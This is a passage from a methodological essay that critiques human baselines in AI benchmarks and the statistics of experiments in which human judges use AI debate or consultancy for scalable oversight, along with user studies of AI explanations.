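This is a fair reason if the question is whether a chatbot helps people who know less than it does, although it would have been better to screen people on separate questions beforehand. It is a poor basis for saying that the model outperforms people, because the researchers had removed people for outperforming the model. With the fifth person back in each group, the unaided averages are

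(4 × 57.2 + 84)/5 ≈ 62.6% on MMLU and (4 × 48.6 + 89)/5 ≈ 56.7% on QuALITY

(calculated from the published figures). The model's lead falls from 8.4 points to 3.0 on MMLU, and from 18.3 to 10.2 on QuALITY.

The finding that the chatbot helped people is less fragile. On MMLU, the four remaining participants averaged 75.4% with it, a gain of 18.2 points. If the fifth person had gained nothing, the average gain would still have been 14.6 points.

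Bowman and colleagues call the exclusion "a real but unavoidable selection effect" and acknowledge that it made it harder to see cases where the chatbot fails to help. They also don't think their results show that chatting with a model would be a good enough way to oversee more capable systems. Participants learned the right answer after each question, but someone overseeing a more capable system on an open question wouldn't have that feedback. Participants also sometimes believed false claims that sounded plausible. Their combined answers to 84 MMLU questions had the highest confidence the scale allowed, but about 19% of those answers were wrong.

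### An average, a vote or the best person

That combined answer came from a vote weighted by confidence. Each person chose an answer and one of five confidence levels, the lowest being 25%. The researchers treated the confidence as a probability, divided the remainder equally among the other three answers, and multiplied each answer's probabilities across people. One person who is certain of answer B can therefore outvote three people who lean towards A with 42% confidence.

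On MMLU, the vote of the four people scored 66.0%, almost nine points more than their average. People who know different things can cover each other's gaps if they have some idea when they are guessing. On QuALITY, where nobody had time to read the whole story, the vote scored only 1.4 points more than the average.

The model's MMLU score also depended on how it was tested. It got 57.2% when the researchers simply asked it each question. Its best score was 65.6%, when they showed it five solved examples, had it reason through each question twenty times, and used a reward model to choose among the attempts.

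| Human score on MMLU | | Model simply asked (57.2%) | Model's best setting (65.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the four people kept | 57.2% | tie | 8.4 points ahead |
| Average of all five | 62.6% | 5.4 points behind | 3.0 points ahead |
| Vote of the four people kept | 66.0% | 8.8 points behind | 0.4 points behind |
| Best person | 84% | 27 points behind | 18 points behind |

The humans' average score is the natural baseline for a claim about replacing one person, and their vote is the natural baseline for a claim about replacing a committee. A model that gets twenty attempts at each question seems more like a committee than like one person answering once, so the comparison with the vote, which is nearly a tie, is arguably fairer.

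The best person's score is a poor baseline because it depends on how many people take the test. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of five people will be about 12 points above the average, and the best of a hundred about 25. *The Shared Word* (2026), a benchmark of Dutch word puzzles, compares models' mistakes with those of its best human annotator. One good annotator can show what kinds of mistakes a person makes, but not how high people can score.

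People and models should also answer the same questions. Bowman and colleagues gave people 100 questions per condition but tested the unaided model on the full set, so the people may have received easier or harder questions than the model did. In *CIVI* (2026), which tests AI search agents on civic information, people answered 150 of the 4,097 questions, and the researchers also scored the models on those 150. People got 92.7% and the best model 77.3%. Across models, accuracy on the 150 questions differed from accuracy on the full set by an average of 1.8 points, which hardly matters for a 15-point gap but would matter for a three-point lead.

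Choosing the shared questions by how well models do on them also biases the comparison. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) asked five French speakers questions from the six topics that models found easiest and the six they found hardest. Some topics will have made the "hardest" list partly because the models were unlucky on those particular questions. The topics weren't chosen using people's scores, so those scores don't have the same bias, and the comparison probably makes the models look a little worse on the hardest topics than new questions would.

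### How uncertain is a baseline of five?

Suppose five experts answer the same 200 questions and score 62%, 68%, 71%, 77% and 82%. Their average is 72% and their standard deviation is 7.8 points, so the standard error is 7.8/√5, or about 3.5 points. With five people, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.78 standard errors to either side, from about 62% to 82%.

A model then scores 78% on these questions. With 200 questions, its standard error is about 2.9 points, which gives an interval from 72.3% to 83.7%. If a chart shows the experts' 72% as a fixed line, the model's interval lies just above it, and the model appears significantly better than the experts.

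But the line has an error too. If the two errors are roughly independent, the standard error of the six-point lead is

√(3.5² + 2.9²) ≈ 4.5 points,

and the 95% interval for the lead runs from about −4 to +16 points. The experts might well be better than the model. Testing the model on more questions would help only a little, because most of the uncertainty comes from having tested five experts.

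The unaided MMLU group's average is more uncertain than the one in this example. Bowman and colleagues did not publish each person's score, but one person got 84% and the other four averaged 57.2%. The interval around the five-person average would extend 15 points to either side if those four had scored the same, and further if they had differed. This calculation is rough, because the method assumes a bell curve and one of the five is an extreme outlier, but a three-point lead for the model clearly means very little.

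Some current baselines are smaller still. *SlackBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on collaborative software projects, used three researchers who had not helped build it. They averaged 84.5%, with a 95% bootstrap interval from 77.0% to 92.0%. When a bootstrap resamples three people, its 95% interval runs from the lowest score to the highest, because one resample in 27 consists of the lowest scorer three times. The range of three people's scores contains the population's median only 75% of the time. A bootstrap that resamples the questions leaves out differences between people. The three researchers could also use AI tools such as Claude Code, so their score measures what people can do with AI.

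Chance errors in the human baseline matter little when the model leads by a wide margin. If the model in the example had scored 95%, the interval for its lead over the average expert would run from about 14 to 32 points, and five experts would be enough to show that the lead was real.

Even then, five experts can't show that the model beats nearly all experts. A model that beats only 55% of experts would still beat all five members of a randomly chosen group in about 5% of studies, since 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05. So beating five out of five experts supports, on its own, only the claim that the model beats slightly more than half of all experts. Beating twenty out of twenty supports the claim that it beats about 86% of them. Readers can reasonably conclude more if the model is far ahead of the best of the five, but then they are assuming something about how much experts differ. A wide margin also doesn't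 make up for testing people under the wrong conditions, as the hurried readers' scores showed.

### The experts behind GPQA

GPQA (Rein et al., 2024) is a standard test for new models. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%. According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field scored 65%. Skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, despite spending an average of more than 30 minutes per question with unrestricted web access.

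The 65% combines chemists answering chemistry questions with physicists answering physics questions, so probably no single expert could match a model that scores 65% on the whole test. But a model that scores 65% in chemistry has only matched the average of a group of specialists and doctoral students, and the best chemists may do much better.

The expert score rises from 65% to 74% when researchers discount errors that the experts identified in retrospect. The higher score may be a better estimate of what experts know, but models do not normally get to review their answers and have some of their mistakes set aside. A comparison in which each side answers once should use 65%. A model that scores 70% is above or below the experts depending on whether researchers discount those errors.

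Developers often report results only on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. A question qualified if both experts who checked it answered correctly and most of the non-experts did not. This selection gives those experts a perfect score on Diamond. New experts would probably score lower, but above the 65% that experts scored on the full test, because Diamond leaves out every question that either of the original experts got wrong. Comparing a model's Diamond score with that 65% is therefore likely to make the model look better than it should. A proper baseline for Diamond needs experts who had no part in selecting its questions.

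### Timing people to measure models

METR, the group that ran the trial with 16 software developers, uses people's speed as a measure of difficulty. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, give each task a length, t, based on how long skilled people take to do it. They then fit

probability that a model succeeds = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where σ is the same S-shaped function that reward models use and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time, so h is called its 50% time horizon.

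Most of the longer tasks were 97 selected from a larger set called HCAST. Contractors made about 460 attempts at HCAST tasks, and the researchers used 286 of the successful ones. They took the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. They estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves, which leaves roughly four successful attempts for each of the other 76 (calculated from the published figures).

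Four attempts give only a rough idea of how long one task takes, but a model's horizon depends on many tasks, so random errors in their lengths largely cancel. Discarding failed attempts produces errors that all go in the same direction and therefore don't cancel. If only the fastest people finish a task within the time they are willing to spend, the recorded length will be too short.

Kwa and colleagues discarded the failures partly because many seemed to have causes that don't apply to models, such as boredom, not knowing the field, or the way contractors were paid. Contractors earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others, so they could gain by giving up early on a hard task and moving to one that paid better. The researchers still expect their length estimates for the longest tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded, to be too low.

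Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the contractors, using the same method as for the models. The result was about 90 minutes, although one might expect about eight hours because the contractors were paid for up to eight hours per task. OpenAI's o3, the best model in the study, had a horizon of 110 minutes, so by this measure it would already have surpassed people. Kwa and colleagues consider the human figure artificially low because of the payment scheme, and do not treat the human and model horizons as directly comparable.

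Their main result was that horizons had doubled about every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days. If every task took people twice as long as recorded, every model's horizon would double and the growth rate would stay the same. But errors that mainly affect long tasks change the rate. Suppose models progress from one-hour to eight-hour tasks in 21 months, which is three doublings, or one every seven months. If the eight-hour tasks are recorded as four hours long, researchers will see only two doublings, one every 10.5 months. The treatment of failed attempts may therefore have made AI progress look slower than it was.

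A time horizon also depends on which people are timed. On a handful of real issues in METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. If the horizon doubles every 207 days, that gap equals 1.3 to 2.4 years of AI progress (calculated from the published figures). The models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict, so a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take two hours for someone new to the project.

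The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a straight-line relationship between the two. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Progress from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

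Models have since advanced far beyond o3, and METR is running short of human data to compare them with. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which projects the trend forward, follows METR's rule of excluding models whose 50% horizon exceeds 16 hours. To measure these models properly, METR would need many people to spend days on tasks that a large share of them would fail, and discarding failures causes the most trouble on those tasks.

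### Questions that people find easy

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) relies on a human standard in a different way. Its benchmark has 544 simple prompts, such as one asking how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in groups of four, each built from a single question. A question could be included only if reviewers judged it easy for people without special expertise and at least one model had got it wrong.

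The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. The main measure is stricter and requires a model to answer all four versions of a question correctly on repeated attempts. On that measure, the top five averaged 85.8%, and the best of them reached 92.4%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies that model as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

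People sometimes get easy questions wrong, so a human score of 100% can't be assumed when judging these scores. Someone who gets one answer in a hundred wrong, at random, would answer four versions of a question correctly on four attempts each only about 85% of the time (0.99¹⁶). With one error in a thousand, the figure is 98%. A human baseline for this kind of measure must therefore be precise enough to distinguish between very low error rates. Estimating a 1% error rate to within half a point takes about 1,500 independent answers, and more if a few people supply them all. The benchmark needs this baseline to show that models are less consistent than people, but not to show that they are inconsistent on simple questions, which only requires comparing models with their own best performance.

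### What a model report should disclose

Many of these problems are visible only if researchers describe how they got the human score. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, a developer that uses a human baseline should describe

- how many people took the test, their qualifications, and how the developer recruited them;
- how they scored, and any differences between their test and the model's;
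- the conditions under which they worked.

The developer should also justify any summary of the human scores that is neither the average nor the measure used for the model, such as the best person's score when the model's score is an average. A developer without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical and offer another point of comparison. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer can give it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

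Bowman and colleagues wrote their paper before the *STREAM (ChemBio)* standard existed, but they disclosed most of what it calls for, including the pay, the time limit and the scores of the two people they removed. Readers can recalculate the averages only because of these disclosures. The standard covers the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test, so a developer could meet it with a baseline of three people as long as the report disclosed that number.

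The standard's summary checklist mentions uncertainty only in its items on the model's performance, but an uncertainty interval is usually more important for the human score. With a group as small as five, developers could publish every person's score. Readers could then calculate the interval and see whether one unusual person had moved the average.

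## Do the debate experiments show that debate helps human judges?

In 2019, Irving and Askell did not know whether human judges were good enough for debate to work, and several teams have since tried to find out. In most of these experiments, each question has one right answer and one wrong answer, and one debater defends each answer to a judge who doesn't know which is right.

Judges might do as well with one well-informed adviser as with two debaters, so their accuracy in debates alone does not show whether the argument between debaters helped them. Michael and colleagues therefore introduced a comparison condition called consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert, the consultant, who defends the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. The consultant may write twice as much per round as each debater, so the judge gets about the same amount to read.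 Judges know that the consultant may be lying, but there is no opponent to point out a lie. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF.

### From two null results to a positive one

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran small debates between people at OpenAI in 2020, mostly about physics problems with counterintuitive answers. They found that a dishonest debater could build a long argument containing a mistake that neither side could confidently locate, even though both knew the conclusion was false. Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran two experiments in 2022 on QuALITY, the set of long stories that Bowman's team also used. Judges could skim the story for 90 seconds. Debaters made one argument each in the first experiment and could also answer their opponent in the second. Debate did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy in either experiment.

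Parrish and colleagues state in the titles of both papers that debate does not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions, but a non-significant result alone cannot show that.

Michael and colleagues kept the stories but changed the design. Judges could see only short passages of the story, which the debaters quoted and the software verified. Judges could also question the debaters and decide when to end the debate, so a dishonest debater could not count on speaking last. The stories were obscure science fiction, and in 91% of debates the judge initially rated the two answers about equally likely.

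The 19 participants produced 154 debates and 96 consultancies with human experts. Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies, and the evidence for this difference is much stronger (p < 0.0001).

### What one judgment can change

The paper's breakdown of mistakes fits 24 wrong judgments in the debates and 25 in the consultancies, so judges were right in 130 of 154 debates and 71 of 96 consultancies. The usual test of two proportions gives p = 0.043. One fewer correct judgment in the debates would have raised the p-value to 0.059, and one more would have lowered it to 0.030. The choice of test matters just as much, because a common correction for counts being whole numbers gives 0.063 on the same data (all calculated from the published figures).

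In all of these cases, the estimated advantage of debate stays at about ten percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly zero to 21. But the result can change from significant to not significant, so a reader who treats p = 0.04 as a success and p = 0.06 as a failure would reach opposite conclusions about whether debate works because of one judge's choice on one story.

These tests also treat every judgment as independent. Michael and colleagues fitted another model, with judge effects, that gave p = 0.0487. If their software didn't correct for the small number of judges, the estimate is 1.97 standard errors from zero. Correcting for 19 judges would then raise the threshold for significance at the 5% level from 1.96 to 2.10 standard errors, and the p-value to about 0.065. The correction should be larger if fewer than 19 people judged both debates and consultancies.

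The model also has no term for debaters, even though the same 19 people wrote all the human arguments. Michael and colleagues checked whether judgments about the same story or question tended to turn out alike, and found little sign of it. This is somewhat reassuring, but they had only about one and a half debates per question, so they could easily have missed a moderate tendency.

### Who judged what, and when

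A larger problem is that the two conditions did not run over the same period. The team collected debates from February to August 2023 but developed consultancy only in June. Participants came and went during the study, and some worked much faster than others. If several strong judges had left in May, their successes would have raised the average for debate but not for consultancy. The model with judge effects can partly correct for changes in who was judging, but not for changes in the same judges over time.

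That second kind of change could favour either condition. By June, many judges had months of practice at working out a hidden story from quotations, which should have helped them with consultancies. But they had much less practice at questioning a lone consultant. In notes on its feedback sessions, the team described participants as already experienced with debates but still learning consultancy. Comparing the consultancies only with debates from June onwards would remove part of the problem but shrink the sample. Randomly assigning each new question to debate or consultancy throughout the project would have avoided most of it.

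Six of the 19 participants were members of the research team, and everyone knew whether they were in a debate or a consultancy. A researcher who hopes that debate works may, without intending to, read a debate more patiently or lie more inventively as a consultant. Judges could not simply choose the result they wanted, because they did not know the right answer and could not see who was arguing until the session was over. Using colleagues makes sense in a pilot, because they are motivated and already understand the rules. In the main experiment, the team could have reported the comparison with and without these six, but its robustness checks don't include this.

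Michael and colleagues disclosed the staggered schedule, the changing pool, the researchers' participation and the lack of independence between debates. Few of the criticisms above would be possible if they had published only the two percentages and the p-value. Their result is best read as a promising estimate that needed a replication with a cleaner design.

### AI debaters and more judgments

The 2023 experiment had already tested language models as debaters, with no sign that debate helped the judges. When GPT-4 wrote the arguments, judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. GPT-4 quoted little from the stories, repeated itself and was bad at defending wrong answers, so judges did not need an opponent to point out its mistakes.

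Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo. To make it more persuasive, they had it write 16 drafts of each argument and used a second model to pick the one most likely to convince a judge. The stories came from the same set, the judges again could not see them, and every session lasted three rounds.

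The team trained 30 people and kept 21 based on how well they agreed with each other and explained their decisions, rather than how often they were right. These 21 judges made 953 judgments about 47 questions and were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. They were more accurate with debate both when they only read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could ask questions (p = 0.048). Being able to ask questions did not make them more accurate in debates.

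This is stronger evidence than the 2023 result, mainly because the same judges worked in both conditions over the same four weeks, and none of them was on the research team. The number of judgments also helps, but less than it seems to, because judgments that share a judge or a question aren't independent. If the advantage of debate varies with a standard deviation of ten points across judges, and by the same amount across questions, the standard error of the difference is about 3.6 points, compared with 2.4 if all the judgments were independent (calculated from the published figures). A ten-point difference is significant either way.

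Khan and colleagues had also run seven earlier rounds while refining the method. Six of them included both conditions, each round with new questions, and debate did better in all six. The rounds are not fully independent, because they drew on the same pool of judges. But they show, as a single p-value cannot, that the advantage held when the questions, prompts and models changed.

The paper's abstract also compares the 88% with 60% for judges who saw no arguments. This comparison is less controlled because the 60% comes from a separate round in January that used 24 other questions. Differences between the questions could explain part of the 28-point gap.

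In these experiments, judges had no prior opinion about the answer. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose a subject on which people do have opinions, asking judges whether claims about COVID-19 were true. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Half of the judges recruited held mainstream views about the disease, and half were sceptics who thought it was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite sources that the judges could not open. After 448 sessions of each kind, accuracy was 70.1% with debate and 60.0% with consultancy.

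That gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if judgments by the same person had a correlation of 0.1, the p-value would be about 0.01 (calculated from the published figures). But the groups were not comparable. Sixty-eight people did the consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The judges in the debate condition were therefore better and had more practice.

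Judges' initial answers were right 63.2% of the time before debates and 61.4% before consultancies, which suggests the chosen 51 did not know much more about COVID-19 than the rest. But the researchers had selected them for how carefully they dealt with arguments, and answers given before they heard any arguments don't measure that. Comparing the 51 judges' debates with their own earlier consultancies would remove the effect of selection, though not of practice.

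### Significant in one group but not in the other

Rahman and colleagues say debate helped judges with mainstream beliefs most. Its advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for them (p < 0.01) and 4.7 points for sceptics (p = 0.2). Neither p-value tests whether debate helped one group more than the other.

To claim that one group gained more than another, researchers have to test the difference between the gains. Suppose one group gains ten points and another gains five, each with a standard error of four. The gains are 2.5 and 1.25 standard errors from zero, so only the first is significant. But the difference between them is five points, with a standard error of √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7, so the data give almost no reason to think that the groups differ.

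Rahman and colleagues ran such a test, accounting for repeated judgments by the same person, and got p = 0.13. Their data are therefore compatible with debate helping both groups equally. The same caution applies to the 2023 paper's claim that more skilled debaters make debate work better and consultancy work worse. Debate's advantage over consultancy was about ten points with human experts and minus two with GPT-4. A test of the difference between these results, calculated from the published figures and treating the judgments as independent, also gives a p-value of about 0.13.

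### One debate for each person

Carro and colleagues avoided repeated judgments by showing each participant a single debate or consultancy. Claude Opus 4.5 argued from its general knowledge rather than from a hidden text. The subjects were scientific and technical ones that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft or mirror-image molecules. Judges chose between two statements, read the arguments and then chose again.

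The main result comes from only 172 of the 507 judges, 92 who read a debate and 80 who questioned a consultant. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, a significant change (p = .028 after correction for multiple tests). With consultancy it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not significant. Carro and colleagues write that debate improves accuracy "whereas consultancy does not".

This again compares a significant result with a non-significant one. The 95% interval for the change under consultancy runs from a loss of about 17 points to a gain of about 12, so consultancy may well have helped. Carro and colleagues describe tests for differences between conditions, but for single human judges they report a direct comparison only between two kinds of debate, not between debate and consultancy.

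Readers can work out the number of people behind each published percentage and compare the groups themselves. After the session, 53 of 92 debate judges and 39 of 80 consultancy judges were right, a difference of about nine points (interval −6 to 24, p ≈ 0.24). The difference is larger when measured by how much each person changed. The debate group gained 16.3 points and the consultancy group lost 2.5 (p ≈ 0.03, uncorrected for the paper's many other tests).

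The tests disagree because the groups started ten points apart. The debate group began at 41.3%, below the 50% that guessing would produce. An unusually low first score is often partly due to bad luck that is unlikely to repeat, so a second score tends to be closer to normal even if nothing has helped (regression to the mean). Here, some judges who had guessed wrong would have guessed right if asked again without a debate. The consultancy group can't show how large this effect was, because it did not start low.

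The low start was partly deliberate. Carro and colleagues wanted about half of the judges to hold a mistaken general belief, for instance that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and judges with such beliefs tend to choose the wrong specific statement too. But in the debate group, these judges got only 20% of the specific questions right at the start, compared with 30% to 38% in the other four groups. Chance is therefore probably part of the reason the 41.3% was so low.

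Two more of the paper's groups provide a useful check. These groups, of 127 and 105 people, also read a debate and answered the same question before and after it, and only then discussed their answers with others. Their accuracy started at 52.0% and 50.5%, close to guessing, and rose by 11.0 and 3.8 percentage points after the debate.

| Group | People | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
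| Debate, main result | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | +16.3 |
| Debate, before group discussion | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | +11.0 |
| Debate, before discussion with AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | +3.8 |
| All three debate groups | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% | +10.2 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | −2.5 |

The combined row is calculated from the published figures. A gain of about ten points among 324 people is much more believable than 16 points among 92, and chance alone would rarely produce it (p < 0.001). Because the combined group started at nearly the same level as the consultancy group, comparing their final accuracy (p ≈ 0.11) and comparing their change in accuracy (p ≈ 0.10) now give similar results. People who read debates did become more accurate, but it remains uncertain whether they did better than they would have with a consultant, mostly because only 80 people tried consultancy.

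These groups may also differ in ways that have nothing to do with debate. Carro and colleagues describe assigning people at random to subtopics but not to conditions. Average pay was £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for the main debate group, partly because the team adjusted pay as the work went on.

The 172 participants provide less evidence about debate and consultancy than Khan's 21 did, because each of the 172 judged only one session. If the true advantage were ten points, a comparison between 92 people and 80 would have about 26% power. Reaching 80% power would take nearly 400 people in each group.

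### Does the benefit transfer?

Another 89 people in the same project read a debate about one subtopic and then answered a question about a different one. For example, someone might read about the American ban on supersonic passenger flights and answer a question about an accident in 2000. The group's accuracy was 58.4%, not significantly better than guessing.

Carro and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions, because people who answered a related question did about as well as those who answered the debated question. The difference was 0.8 points, with a 95% interval from −15.0 to +13.3.

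An interval that wide can't show that two scores are equal. If the benefit had not carried over at all and people had scored 50% on the new question, the main debate group would have been about eight points ahead, which is well inside the interval. So the data are just as compatible with no transfer as with complete transfer.

To show that the results are similar, researchers need to decide beforehand the largest difference they would ignore and collect enough data for the whole confidence interval to fit within that limit. With a limit of five points in either direction and a true difference of zero, they would need about 2,000 people per group for an 80% chance of success. With groups of 92 and 89, an estimate close to zero is mostly luck.

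### What has held up

The four experiments that included consultancy all favour debate, by a similar amount.

| Experiment | Judges | Judgments | Debate | Consultancy | How the conditions ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 19 | 154 and 96 | 84% | 74% | Consultancy began four months later |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 | 953 in total | 88% | 78% | Same judges, same weeks |
| Rahman and colleagues | 51 and 68 | 448 each | 70% | 60% | Consultancy first, then debate with selected judges |
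| Carro and colleagues | 92 and 80 | 92 and 80 | 58% | 49% | Separate groups |

The first two rows describe the human experts of 2023 and the AI experts of 2024. Four estimates are nine or ten points, but their standard errors range from roughly three to eight points and the tasks were very different, so agreement this close is partly coincidence. It is reasonable to believe that debate beats this form of consultancy in at least some settings, mostly because of Khan's experiment.

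The experiments also agree that consultancy does worse because a lone expert can talk people out of a right answer. Among Carro's judges who were right at the start, 44% ended up wrong after a consultancy, compared with 16% across the three debate groups. Debate was no better than consultancy at correcting judges who started wrong, with 35% ending up right after a debate and 41% after a consultancy (calculated from the published figures). Rahman and colleagues found the same pattern. Depending on their initial confidence, 27% to 41% of judges who began with the right answer abandoned it after a consultancy, compared with 12% to 20% after a debate. The gains for judges who began with the wrong answer did not differ clearly between the two formats.

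In the experiments with hidden stories, judges in consultancies most often made mistakes because they could not get a dishonest consultant to reveal the decisive passage. This contributed to 52% of the mistakes in 2023 and 74% in 2024. In a debate, an opponent would have had a strong incentive to quote that passage.

If this explanation is right, the size of the advantage depends on how often the consultant lies. In Rahman's data, judges were right 84% of the time when the consultant defended the truth and 37% when it did not. An even mix of the two gives the reported 60%. If the consultant had defended the truth 70% of the time and judges had behaved the same way, consultancy would have matched debate. At 90%, it would have reached 79% and beaten debate by nine points (calculated from the published figures). Debate looks most useful against an expert who is wrong very often, which is the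 situation its inventors worry about, but a ten-point advantage there does not imply the same advantage over an ordinary chatbot.

The evidence is weaker when judges have some access to the facts. In the three experiments where debate had the clearest advantage, the experts had a text or a set of sources that judges could not open. Parrish's judges could skim the story, and debate did not help them significantly. Carro's experiment had no hidden text, and its comparison of debate with consultancy is inconclusive. Carro and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Zachary Kenton and others, in which AI judges with no text hidden from them did not consistently do better with debate than by answering directly.

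Michael's team hid the text, lengthened the debates and let judges ask questions all at once, so comparing their results with Parrish's can't show which change mattered. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that debate works by giving judges information they lack. Khan found that questions from the judge made no difference to accuracy in debates, which rules out the questions as the explanation. An experiment could separate the other two changes by showing the same debates to judges who can skim the story and judges who can't.

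## Do user studies measure whether people are helped, or whether they feel helped?

The debate experiments had answer keys, so researchers could count how often judges were right. Many studies of people using AI record something easier to measure, such as how much participants trust a system, whether they prefer it or whether they feel they understand it. Others use a stand-in task, an artificial exercise meant to predict how people would do on the real one. A larger sample doesn't correct for measuring the wrong thing. If a tool makes people more confident but no more accurate, testing ten thousand of them only gives a more precise estimate of the rise in confidence.

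Small teams are especially likely to measure whether people feel helped, because a rating takes seconds and needs no answer key. Ratings may also change more than performance does. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 74% to 84%, the example used earlier, takes about 256 people per group with 80% power. If the same method raised the share of people who call it helpful from 50% to 80%, about 36 per group would be enough. A team that can recruit 40 people per group can therefore get a convincing result about feelings much more easily than one about accuracy.

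Feelings can also be wrong. Becker's developers, for instance, misjudged even whether AI had made them faster.

### Plates of food

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues tested whether stand-in tasks and ratings predict performance. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals, and a simulated AI system judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients. The system was right 75% of the time. It explained half of its judgments by showing four similar meals and the other half by listing the ingredients it had recognised.

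In the stand-in task, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In the other experiment, 102 people made their own judgments about the meals, and 65 of them received the AI's advice with both kinds of explanation.

| Measure | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by people predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by people making decisions | 37% | 63% |
| Decisions correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
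| Decisions correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

A team that ran only the stand-in task, in which people predict the AI's decision, would have concluded that people prefer explanations that show similar meals. People making their own decisions preferred the ingredient lists, but a team that followed this preference would have chosen the explanations that left people worse at catching the AI's mistakes (p = 0.01). Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the preference reversed because people have to study an explanation to predict the AI's decision, but can skim it and accept the advice when making their own.

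The 15-point gap in catching mistakes comes from only about three wrong recommendations per person for each kind of explanation, but the team repeated both experiments and got the same main results, which makes it more believable. The evidence is weaker for another of their findings, that people with explanations were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for people who saw only the AI's advice (p = 0.02). The test counted about 2,000 answers as independent, although just 19 people had worked without explanations. If answers by the same person had a correlation of 0.05, the p-value would be about 0.12 (calculated from the published figures).

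Researchers sometimes have to use stand-in tasks. Asking volunteers to make a biological weapon would be unethical, so uplift trials use safer laboratory work. In their paper on harmful uplift, Vaccaro and colleagues propose first checking that a stand-in predicts performance on similar tasks, for example by explaining more than 25% of the variation in new data. This is a weak requirement, since it leaves up to three quarters of the variation unexplained, but a trial that meets it has at least some evidence that its task is relevant.

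### Explanations that persuade

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people online and measured their decisions on three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. Each condition had about 100 people. They picked questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone, so that each could correct the other's mistakes.

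On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time. The 95% interval for the explanation's effect runs from about −2.5 to +0.6 points (calculated from the published figures). The effect is not significant, but the interval rules out all but a tiny benefit, at least for the 50 reviews in the study.

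The average hides that, on the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could easily see the AI's mistakes there.

Participants in Bansal and colleagues' study liked explanations, particularly expert-written ones that also argued for the alternative when the AI was unsure. On beer reviews, 70% of participants with these explanations called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. The figures were 65% and 49% for book reviews, and 63% and 45% for law questions. Accuracy did not significantly improve on any of the three tasks. The researchers did not test the ratings for significance because they had not pre-registered hypotheses about them. Still, a team that had collected only ratings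 would probably have recommended the explanations.

### Better than whom?

Even a study that measures performance has to choose a comparison. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time with an AI's advice, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. The advice made people much more accurate, but using the AI's answers directly would have been more accurate still.

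Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the people or the AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). The second comparison slightly overstates the shortfall, because the higher of two measured scores is more likely to have benefited from luck.

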